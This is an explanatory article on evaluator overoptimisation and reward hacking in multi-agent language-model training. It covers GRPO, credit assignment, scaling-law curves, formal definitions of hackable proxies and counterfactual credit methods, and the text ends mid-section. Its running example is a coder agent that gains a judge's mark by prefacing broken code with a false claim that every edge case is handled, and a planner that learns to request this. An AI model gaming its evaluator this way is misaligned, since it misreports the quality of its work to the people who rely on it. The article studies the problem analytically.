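# Evaluator overoptimisation in multi-agent training, and what sharper credit signals do to it

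## How a team of agents is trained against a score

Evaluator overoptimisation occurs when training an AI system past some point keeps raising its score while the quality of its work stalls or gets worse. The problem is more complicated when several AI agents train as a team, because the team usually earns one score at the end of a job and someone has to decide how much credit each agent deserves. Researchers have found increasingly precise ways to assign that credit. There was a warning in March 2026, not backed by a test, that the added precision might also lead agents to find flaws in the score sooner.

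An agent here is usually a large language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, together with instructions for a role and sometimes tools such as a web browser. An agent team is several agents that work on one task by exchanging messages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) lists six common team layouts, including one with a planner, an executor and a critic. The company Moonshot has reported that its Kimi K2.5 system uses up to 100 sub-agents under one coordinating agent.

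In a simple example with two agents, a planner reads a programming request and writes a plan, and a coder writes the program from the request and the plan. A third model, the judge, reads the finished program and gives it a mark between 0 and 1. The judge cannot run the program, so it has to go by how the code reads. The designers also run a set of tests on the programs now and then, but they never use the results in training.

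### The score and what it stands for

The judge is the evaluator in this example, a word that covers whatever produces the training score. Its mark is the proxy score, because it stands in for what the designers want, which is programs that work. True performance is how well the team did the task, measured by something the agents do not train on: here, the share of tests that a program passes. (Tests can have holes too, but the example treats these as sound.)

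*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) divides evaluators into three broad kinds. A reward model is a neural network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. An AI judge uses another language model's judgements instead of human ones. A verifier is a program that checks something definite, such as whether code passes its unit tests or a final answer matches the known one. All of them leave something out. Reward models tend to overvalue an authoritative tone and tidy formatting, because people often approved of both in the comparisons. The scores from an AI judge reflect its blind spots, and a verifier that checks only final answers gives full marks to a lucky guess even when the reasoning before it is invented.

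Omissions like these create loopholes, which are ways to raise the proxy score without improving true performance. The coder might open a broken program with a comment stating that the code handles every edge case, and a judge with no means of checking might raise its mark. The over-reward gap measures the size of the error: it is the proxy score minus true performance on the same outputs. A program with a mark of 0.8 that passes 30% of its tests has a gap of 0.5. (Wang and colleagues subtract in the other order, so their "proxy gap" for the same program would be −0.5.)

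A flawed evaluator may do little harm at first. Before training, agents find its loopholes only by accident, and ordinary programs that read well usually run well too. Strong training pushes the agents toward kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's own training, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. Wang and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Evaluator overoptimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy score still means better true performance.

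### The training loop

The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. A widely used recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a single model on mathematics problems. The model first makes several attempts at the same problem, and the evaluator scores each of them. The training program then works out an advantage for every attempt:

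advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

An attempt that scores above the average gets a positive advantage, and one that scores below it gets a negative advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread, keeps advantages comparable across problems. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a second survey by the same author, gives a version that omits the division. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and moves on to the next problem. *DeepSeekMath* drew questions from a set of about 144,000 and sampled 64 attempts at each.

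Older methods train a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict what score to expect. GRPO uses the group average instead. An attempt's advantage then depends entirely on how it compares with the other attempts at the same prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If one attempt uses a loophole and the others do not, it can score well above the average, and training reinforces it strongly. Once every attempt uses the loophole, it adds nothing to any attempt's advantage, but by then the model has already learned to use it.

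Suppose the planner and the coder make four attempts at one request. The figures are invented.

| Attempt | Judge's mark | Share of tests passed | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear program that mostly works | 0.8 | 0.8 | +1 |
| Broken program with a confident comment | 0.8 | 0.3 | +1 |
| Terse program, hard to read, that works | 0.4 | 0.9 | −1 |
| Muddled program | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1 |

The update reinforces the confident comment as strongly as the clear program, and it discourages the best program of the four. Comparing averages would not reveal this, because the average mark and the average share of tests passed are both 0.6, so the judge is neither generous nor harsh over the whole group. If training continued until the team produced only attempts like the two with the highest marks, the average mark would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 while the share of tests passed fell from 0.6 to 0.55. This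 is a small version of the curves that researchers have traced for real reward models.

Designers usually limit this process with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far training has moved a model's behaviour from where it started. *DeepSeekMath* describes such a penalty as the standard way to limit over-optimisation of a reward model, and includes one with a weight of 0.04 in its own runs. The penalty discourages a coder from departing from its original habits, whether the departure leads to better programs or only to more confident comments.

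### Who deserves the credit

In its basic form, GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. This is crude but workable for a short answer by one model, but long jobs are harder. Zhang's survey of credit methods cites a set-up in which software-engineering agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per job. Over a run that long, a uniform advantage can penalise a wrong command at turn 3 and the dozens of sound actions after it equally. Working out which part of a run caused its result is called the credit assignment problem.

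Training a team also requires working out which member caused the result. The simplest approach is a shared reward, which gives every agent the full team score, whatever it did. For example, a planner might respond to every request with "Read the request carefully and write good code." The coder ignores this, writes a good program unaided and scores 0.8. Both the coder's work and the empty plan get an advantage of +1. On another attempt, the planner writes a useful plan but the coder makes an unrelated mistake, so the plan gets an advantage of −1.

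Over many runs, these accidents cancel out. A plan that changes nothing gets about as much blame as credit, and a plan that helps the coder gets more credit than blame. So a shared reward does push the planner toward higher scores on average, but the noise around that average gets worse as more decisions share one score. Zhang's survey of agent teams calls this effect credit diffusion and describes it only qualitatively, without proving a rate.

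In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found an idle teammate in ReMA, a system in which one agent plans and monitors while another carries out the reasoning. Every turn in ReMA receives the same credit, based on the final answer. To measure how much a message mattered, they blocked the model's attention to it and recorded how far the model's predictions for the next message shifted. Both agents had substantial influence before training. Afterwards the reasoning agent had much less, and it often returned blank messages or copied its partner's. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, went from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of three problems, which is too small to mean much on its own.

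In that team, unlike the one with the useless planner, the idle agent was the one meant to do the work. The shared reward was one cause, but Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a term in the training formula that divides each attempt's update by its number of turns. If a short exchange and a long one earn the same score, the short one gets a larger update per turn, and exchanges with an idle agent tend to be short. Removing the term helped but did not fully solve the problem.

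### Sharper ways to give credit

A credit signal is a number that measures how much one agent, or one message, contributed to the score. Besides the shared reward, three kinds matter for what follows.

Counterfactual credit is the actual score minus the score the team would have received if one agent or message had been different. If the planner's plan leads to a score of 0.8 and other plans for the same request average 0.5, the plan's credit is +0.3. An empty plan that the coder ignores gets roughly zero credit.

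A per-agent grade is a mark that a judge gives directly to one agent's contribution. The judge might read the plan on its own and give it 0.7, then read the program and give it 0.4.

A process reward is a score for an intermediate step instead of the final result. For example, the planner might receive 0.2 for listing the edge cases, before the coder writes any code.

The categories can overlap, since a judge that scores every message from every agent gives both per-agent grades and process rewards. MAPPA, a January 2026 method that Zhang describes in the survey of credit methods, uses an AI evaluator to score each action in this way.

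Counterfactual credit depends on what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, and teams that communicate in text can often run that alternative. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, C3, that returns to a chosen point in the written record of a run, replaces one message with an alternative from the same agent, and lets the rest of the team finish the job. C3 repeats this several times for each of several alternatives, then compares each alternative's average score with the average of the others. One of the paper's test teams has the same structure as the planner and the coder, with one agent writing a plan and the other writing the solution that is graded.

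Replacing an agent's message is different from deleting the agent. Deleting a planner, for example, leaves the coder with a blank where the plan should be, which may never happen in normal runs, and Chen and colleagues prove that adding more runs does not shrink the resulting error. The guarantee for their own method requires that the record contain everything that affects what happens next, or that the rerun redraw whatever is missing at random with the right probabilities. It does not hold if there is a hidden memory or if a live website has changed since the original run.

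Only sampling noise remains. With *n* alternatives and *c* reruns of each, the variance of one credit estimate is σ²*n* / (*c*(*n* − 1)), where σ² is the variance of the score across reruns of the same message. With four alternatives and four reruns of each, the variance is σ²/3. The formula does not include the number of agents, but with a fixed total budget, a longer workflow leaves fewer reruns for each decision.

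For the two-agent team, Chen and colleagues ranked the alternatives using four reruns of each, then compared that ranking with one from an independent reference set of sixteen reruns. The rank correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two such reference sets. A critic, a network trained on the same runs to predict the score, reached 0.29. Training with C3 also beat the stronger of two rival methods by 8.28 percentage points on MATH500, averaged over five training runs. This kind of credit is sharper than a shared reward because it attaches to a single decision and carries less noise. However, the gain comes from mathematics problems with known answers, which leave an evaluator much less room for error than a judge has when it reads code it cannot run.

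Per-agent grades and process rewards can also sharpen credit, but they add new scores, whereas counterfactual credit only divides up the existing one. Zhang's survey of agent teams lists a way to game each kind of reward. For example, agents can idle under a shared reward, or pad the work with extra steps when each step is rewarded. Zhang also suggests that more detailed scoring brings smaller gains because it gives agents more to exploit, but only as a hypothesis, because the studies differ too much to compare.

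Even perfect counterfactual credit measures only how much an action contributed to the judge's mark. If one of the planner's alternatives tells the coder to "Begin with a comment saying that every edge case is covered", and this raises the mark by 0.3, the plan earns as much credit as one that raised the mark by the same amount by making the program work. Under a shared reward, variation in the coder's attempts could have hidden the effect of either plan. More precise credit from a flawed evaluator could therefore lead the agents to learn the task faster, the flaw faster, or both.

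## Theory and measurement: how true performance falls as the score rises

Researchers have to measure true performance alongside the proxy score to find out how far training can push against a flawed evaluator before it does harm. Having people judge true performance is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used another model instead. Their models belong to the GPT-3 generation, but papers from 2026 still use their curves as a starting point.

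### The gold model and its imitators

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They called it the gold model and treated its score as the truth. A language model generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons to predict those labels.

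The researchers then optimised a policy against each proxy and also recorded the gold score, which serves here as true performance. A policy is a way of choosing what to do. For a language model, it is the probabilities the model gives to possible answers.

They optimised with reinforcement learning, using Proximal Policy Optimization (the older method that GRPO simplifies), and with best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. A larger n puts more optimisation pressure on the proxy.

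Gao and colleagues plotted both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Picking the best of 1,000 answers therefore gives a divergence of about 5.9 and a d of about 2.4. In reinforcement learning, d grows as training goes on.

The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. These formulas fitted the gain over the original policy:

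best-of-n sampling: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α sets how quickly true performance improves at the start, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several, not by deriving them from theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

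### A worked peak

With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.4, the reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β − β log d, which reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1 = 1.5. The gain therefore peaks at d ≈ 4.5, where it is βd, or about 1.8. It falls back to zero when log d = α/β = 2.5, at d ≈ 12.2.

| d | KL divergence | Gain in true performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 |
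| 8 | 64 | 1.3 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.2 |

Gao and colleagues scaled the gold score to have a variance of 1, so a gain of 1.8 would be 1.8 standard deviations. The proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so it doesn't reveal that the gold score has peaked at d = 4.5. With this formula, the gain always falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, whatever the coefficients. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance.

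Larger proxies were more robust to overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Lowering β in the example from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d ≈ 4.5 to d ≈ 10.3 and raises the best gain from 1.8 to 3.1. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, and β again fell as the proxies grew.

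More comparison data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same over-reward gap. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result doesn't support the idea that a more capable policy automatically exploits a proxy faster.

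The KL penalty that designers usually add acted like early stopping. The policy stopped at a smaller distance, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty, and the over-reward gap was larger. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

### Why the curve bends

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, with both following a bell curve. Among answers whose proxy score is one point above average, the expected gold score is then above average by

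variance of gold ÷ (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, only half of every extra point is real improvement. A higher score still means a better answer on average, so the gold score would never fall.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after extra length stops helping. β falls as the proxy gets larger, which fits this explanation because a larger proxy should generalise better, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. It also does not cover a policy that deliberately manipulates its evaluator. The models of 2022 were too weak to do that, and Gao and colleagues caution that the curves may no longer hold once models can.

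The smooth curves are also averages over many prompts, so someone who inspected only a few prompts could easily miss the overall pattern or see its reverse. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the top answer was a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer was about potholes, and its gold score was higher than the sponge's.

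One remedy is to collect fresh comparisons during training and build a new proxy from them. If a run of total distance d is split into k equal stages, each with a new proxy, and the coefficients stay the same, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each further stage adds less. Wang and colleagues also describe diminishing returns from repeated retraining. Gao and colleagues did not test the assumptions behind the formula's prediction.

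### The same shape with other evaluators

Direct alignment algorithms train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, which raised hopes that they would avoid overoptimisation. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related algorithms on a summarisation task, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL constraint. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

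All three algorithms produced the same rise and fall in performance, except that the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. With loose constraints, performance often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 2022 formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The evidence for the rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for the logarithm in the formula.

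Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the preference data constrains the policy. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, A, B and C, with one rater preferring A to B and another preferring B to A. A policy that splits its choices between A and B and one that always gives C, which no rater has seen, satisfy DPO's training objective equally well. Real preference data covers a minute fraction of possible answers, so it leaves many such solutions possible.

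AI judges show the pattern too. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on votes for short stories and used it as the gold evaluator. They trained smaller judges on its choices, then used those judges to supervise policies that wrote new stories. Training raised one 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold evaluator from 60.0% to 83.2% on a fixed set of pairs. This judge reasoned before giving its verdict. The policy it supervised rose to a gold Elo rating (a score computed from head-to-head comparisons) of 803, then fell to 501. That was below the 542 that a policy supervised by the untrained version of the judge had at that stage.

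Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on the fixed pairs at every size, but judges that answered directly led to better peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal accuracy on held-out data resist optimisation equally well, and these results are evidence against that. However, the two kinds of judge also differed in how they learned, which confounds the comparison, and a follow-up with another reference judge was inconclusive. The results still give a reason to doubt that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test shows how long training against it stays safe.

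Scoring by a written checklist does not prevent the decline either. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a medical run evaluated on questions unlike those in training. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then slipped, while the proxy score rose to 72%. The over-reward gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points.

### How much data supports how much optimisation

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not find a tidy law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. They model optimisation as picking the best item from a pile whose true values follow a bell curve, guided only by comparisons between some of the items. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that

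gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true values and p is the fraction of items that suit a given prompt.

The limit in K follows from best-of-n selection. The best of n draws from a bell curve is about σ√(2 log n) above average, and selecting it requires a KL divergence of about log n. The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M items, of which only a fraction p suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about other items, so on average the policy cannot beat the best of roughly 2pM items. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a smaller budget leaves information unused and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

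More data therefore helps only slowly. Aouad and colleagues increased M from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase that raises √log M by only about 40%. A 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preferences, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. The best gold score each proxy could reach followed √log M closely, with R² (the share of variation that a fit explains) between 0.947 and 0.992 across ten settings. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √log M without label noise (R² of 0.990 against 0.992) and slightly better with it. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root, but the exact form is less certain.

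The bound limits the best gain a policy can reach but does not describe how true performance falls after that. The experiment only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool and did not train a policy, so the advice about KL budgets still needs to be tested in a training run.

### When a proxy can be hacked

Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make true performance rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. This proxy scores every output wrongly but ranks them all correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true performance can instead improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the same behaviour that optimisation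 favours.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the underlying question precise. Write J(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, over some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy is hackable over a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy score while lowering true performance. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and optimising it within the set cannot lower true performance.

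Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen, as long as the robot either always or never cleans a given room.

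The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, for a proxy score and a true value of 0.5 each. Another cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen always, for a proxy score of 0.4 and a true value of 1.4, so the worse policy has the higher proxy score. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that, over the set of all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The same is true when the set includes only policies that score close to the maximum.

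The judge that cannot run code is hackable, because it scores a broken program with a confident comment above a terse one that works. Language models sample their words at random, so the result from Skalse and colleagues is discouraging for anyone hoping to write a simplified but safe score. However, a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and should validate a trained policy before deploying it.

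They acknowledge that the definition is strict. It depends on whether a harmful change exists, even if training never finds it. It also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value although, as they note, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object that a standard almost no proxy can meet does not help in choosing one. They require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before training. They define hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves true performance below that of the base policy. On the worked curve above, overoptimisation starts at d ≈ 4.5, but hacking by this definition occurs only beyond d ≈ 12.2. Between the two, further training lowers true performance, but the model is still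 better than it was at the start.

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition leads to a penalty that compares the situations and actions two policies lead to, whereas KL penalties usually compare only the actions the policies take. Their penalty uses the χ² divergence, which punishes behaviour that was rare under the base policy much more severely than KL divergence does. They prove that optimising the proxy minus a suitable penalty of this kind guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward. In four settings, including traffic control and training from human feedback, this penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual one.

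### From one policy to a team

Each curve in this section comes from training one policy against one scorer, with the score given to a whole answer. No experiment divides credit between agents or measures a team's over-reward gap. Skalse and colleagues' definition extends to teams if one treats the agents' combined behaviour as a single policy. Dividing an existing score differently between the agents does not change how hackable it is, because J_proxy and J_true stay the same.

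The curves are harder to transfer. When a planner writes a message and a coder replies to it, the KL divergence of the whole exchange is the planner's divergence plus the coder's average divergence given the plans it receives. At d = 4.5, the total divergence is about 20. Most of that might come from the planner, with the coder hardly changed, or each agent might account for about half. A curve with a single α and β treats these cases as the same, even though the loophole may be entirely within one agent's control.

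Gao and colleagues also found that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they note that a tiny, well-chosen change to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially. Changing the credit signal changes the direction of each update, and perhaps how fast the team learns. A curve fitted to a team under a shared reward would therefore not show where true performance peaks under counterfactual credit, and researchers would have to refit the coefficients.

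## Theory: how sharper credit could speed up or slow down gaming

Researchers worked on sharper credit long before language models formed teams. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, asked how to pay many separate learning programs so that their individual efforts raise one overall score. Researchers now call one family of such payoffs difference rewards:

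D_i = G(z) − G(z with agent i's action replaced by a default)

G is the team's score, and z stands for the actions of all the agents together. The default might be doing nothing.

The second term does not depend on agent i's action, so if agent i switches actions while its teammates' actions stay fixed, D_i changes by exactly as much as G. Payoffs with this property are called "factored", and *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general rule that subtracting any function of the other agents' moves from G preserves it. An agent with a factored payoff cannot profit at the team's expense, which was the purpose of the design. But D_i also reproduces every mistake in G, so if a judge adds 0.3 for a confident comment, the coder's difference reward rises by 0.3 too.

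A shared reward is factored as well, since it is simply G. Its weakness is noise. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* (2003), measure this with a quantity they call learnability, which is roughly

learnability = change in the payoff when the agent changes its action ÷ spread of the payoff caused by everything else

When a large team shares a reward, most of the variation in each agent's reward comes from the other agents. Subtracting a well-chosen term from the reward removes much of this variation and leaves the agent's own effect on G intact.

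Tumer and Wolpert tried this on 100 imperfect measuring devices, each with its own fixed error. One learner per device decided whether to include it in a subset, and the goal was for the subset's errors to average close to zero. Learners rewarded with the shared score did poorly over runs of 200 steps. The best results came from rewarding each learner with the actual score minus the average score over its own possible actions. With 1,000 devices, the gap between the results from this reward and those from a simple search reached a factor of twenty.

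The score in that problem was the exact error of the chosen subset, so faster learning could only help. If the figures for some devices had been wrong, the same payoff would have led the learners just as efficiently to a subset that only looked accurate.

### From predicting alternatives to running them

COMA (Counterfactual Multi-Agent policy gradients), a method from 2018, uses the same comparison with an agent's average action. A critic predicts the score for every action the agent could have taken, with its teammates' actions held fixed. The credit is then

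credit = predicted score of the chosen action − average predicted score of all the agent's actions

where the average weights each action by how likely the agent was to choose it. Suppose an agent has three moves with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the critic predicts scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The average is 0.56, so the moves earn −0.16, +0.04 and +0.34.

This works when the agent has a short list of possible moves. A language model's move is a whole message, and nobody can list every message it might have written. The critic also adds its own errors to the evaluator's, because an agent can earn credit for a message that the critic predicts will score well, even if the prediction is wrong.

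C3, the method from Chen and colleagues that reruns a team from a chosen point, removes the critic. With n alternative plans, each scored by rerunning the rest of the job, plan j earns

credit_j = average score of plan j − average score of the other n − 1 plans

The second average leaves out plan j so that a good plan doesn't raise the average it is compared against. The comparison also removes the effect of the request's difficulty, because all the plans answer the same request.

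Chen and colleagues prove that this credit is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages to the plan's expected score minus the expected score of a typical plan from the same planner. The proof requires a complete record of the run, independent alternatives and reruns, and a number of reruns that does not depend on the results. If the training program stopped rerunning a plan as soon as it scored well, plans that scored well by chance would get too much credit.

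In the main training result, C3 reached 82.8% accuracy on MATH500, against 74.5% for MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same group-normalised score, and 69.3% for MAPPO, which uses a critic. All three had a limit of 512 tokens per message. When Chen and colleagues trained and tested at 2,048 tokens, C3's lead almost vanished. C3 reached 89.5%, MAPPO 88.9%, and MAGRPO 89.0% before its training became unstable and its accuracy collapsed. The untrained team scored 88.5% at that length, higher than the C3 team at 512 tokens. Much of the large gain at 512 tokens may therefore have come from learning to finish within the limit. That skill is useful when messages have to be short, but gaining it is weaker evidence that sharper credit improves mathematical reasoning.

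The first version of the C3 paper, from March 2026, included an untested warning about gaming in its impact statement. The revised version has no impact statement and omits the warning. Its closest remark is that C3 "is exact for the terminal reward it is given", which does not address what happens when that reward is wrong.

### What the credit contains

The C3 formula makes it possible to work out what happens with a flawed judge. A plan's expected score is its expected true performance plus its expected over-reward gap. Since the formula only averages and subtracts, the credit splits in the same way:

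credit_j = (true performance of plan j − average of the others) + (over-reward gap of plan j − average of the others) + noise

Chen and colleagues do not make this split, but it follows directly from their definition. The example below uses invented figures for four plans and assumes enough reruns to make the noise negligible.

| Plan | Judge's mark | Tests passed | Credit from true performance | Credit from judge's error | Total credit |
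|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the edge cases | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Asks for a confident comment | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Generic advice | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Misreads the request | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The plan that asks for a comment is no more useful than the generic one, but it gets as much credit as the best plan. It also lowers the credit of the other three plans by 0.1 each, because they are compared with its inflated mark. More reruns would not help, since they would only make the estimates of these totals more precise.

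A judge can also make random errors. It might give the same program 0.7 on one reading and 0.9 on another. Chen and colleagues point out that a judge's variance adds to the variance of the score, and their formula for the noise in C3 covers it. Averaging four reruns halves the standard deviation of this error, and averaging sixteen cuts it to a quarter. Averaging does not remove a consistent preference for confident comments, so C3 treats that preference as part of the plan's value.

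Some errors are consistent within a request but vary across requests. A judge might overrate recursion on one request because it misinterprets the problem, and underrate it on the next. Reruns of a single request repeat the same mistake, so C3 would credit recursion wrongly each time, but over many requests the updates would largely cancel. Agents are most likely to form habits from errors that recur in the same direction across requests and reward something easy to reproduce, such as a confident comment.

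### How many samples it takes to find a loophole

Lower noise lets training detect smaller effects. Suppose an action changes the score by δ and the score otherwise varies with standard deviation σ. Averaging n samples reduces the random error to σ/√n. If an effect stands out once it is twice that error, finding it takes about

n = (2σ/δ)²

A pass-or-fail score has a standard deviation of 0.5 when half the attempts pass. Suppose sharper credit cuts that to 0.2.

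| Effect on the score | Samples needed at σ = 0.5 | Samples needed at σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A loophole worth 0.1 | 100 | 16 |
| A real improvement worth 0.3 | 11 | 2 |

Both discoveries come about six times sooner, so sharper credit does not favour the loophole over the improvement. But training runs have limited budgets, and in this example noise would hide the judge's smaller flaws until the budget ran out. With 50 samples, the team at σ = 0.5 would find only the real improvement, while the team at σ = 0.2 would also find the loophole.

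Noise hides small effects whatever their source, so it protects against gaming only when the loophole is worth less than the real improvement. If the loophole were worth 0.3 and the real improvement 0.1, the noisy team would find only the loophole, and sharper credit would bring the real improvement within reach. Sharper credit could therefore be safer than a shared reward when a crude evaluator has one large flaw, but more dangerous when a careful evaluator has many small ones. The formula does not show which case is more common.

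How the noise is reduced also matters, because averaging reruns doesn't save any runs by itself. Reducing σ from 0.5 to 0.2 takes 6.25 runs per estimate, so 16 estimates take 100 runs, the same number as without averaging. To find the loophole with fewer runs, the method has to hold something fixed that would otherwise vary.

C3 reduces the noise in credit for agents late in a chain. Suppose the coder's scores have a variance of 0.25, of which 0.21 comes from the quality of the plans it receives. Comparing only programs written from the same plan removes that 0.21 and leaves 0.04, a standard deviation of 0.2. This doesn't help the planner, because most of the noise in its scores comes from what the coder does afterwards, and only averaging can reduce that. C3 does save some computation, since reruns start partway through a job. In Chen and colleagues' training runs, two plans with four solutions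 each took 10 messages per problem, compared with 16 for eight separate runs.

The speed-up should therefore be greatest for the last agents in a chain. They often write the output that the judge reads, so they are well placed to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

One objection to the whole calculation is that training responds to an effect even before it stands out from the noise. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting a counterfactual score leaves an agent's average update unchanged, provided that score does not depend on what the agent wrote. Under that condition, counterfactual credit and a shared reward push the agent toward a loophole equally hard on average. With very small updates, the noise in a shared reward would average out over many steps, and the agent would drift toward the loophole at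 about the same rate under either signal.

The warning that sharper credit speeds up gaming is more plausible for training recipes that make larger updates when noise falls. Designers might choose larger updates because training is more stable. Recipes such as GRPO scale updates up automatically, because they divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores, σ. An effect of 0.1 on the score becomes an advantage of about 0.2 when σ is 0.5, and 0.5 when σ is 0.2. This drop in σ makes the update toward a loophole 2.5 times as strong, along with the update toward any real improvement of the same size.

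### How sharper credit could hold gaming back

Counterfactual credit cancels any overrating that all the alternatives share. In the table of four plans, the judge overrated every plan by at least 0.1. Raising all four marks by a further 0.2 would leave every credit unchanged. GRPO already cancels an error common to all attempts at the same request, but counterfactual credit also cancels errors caused by a teammate. If the coder always adds a confident comment, the marks for all the alternative plans rise equally, and the planner gets no credit for the increase.

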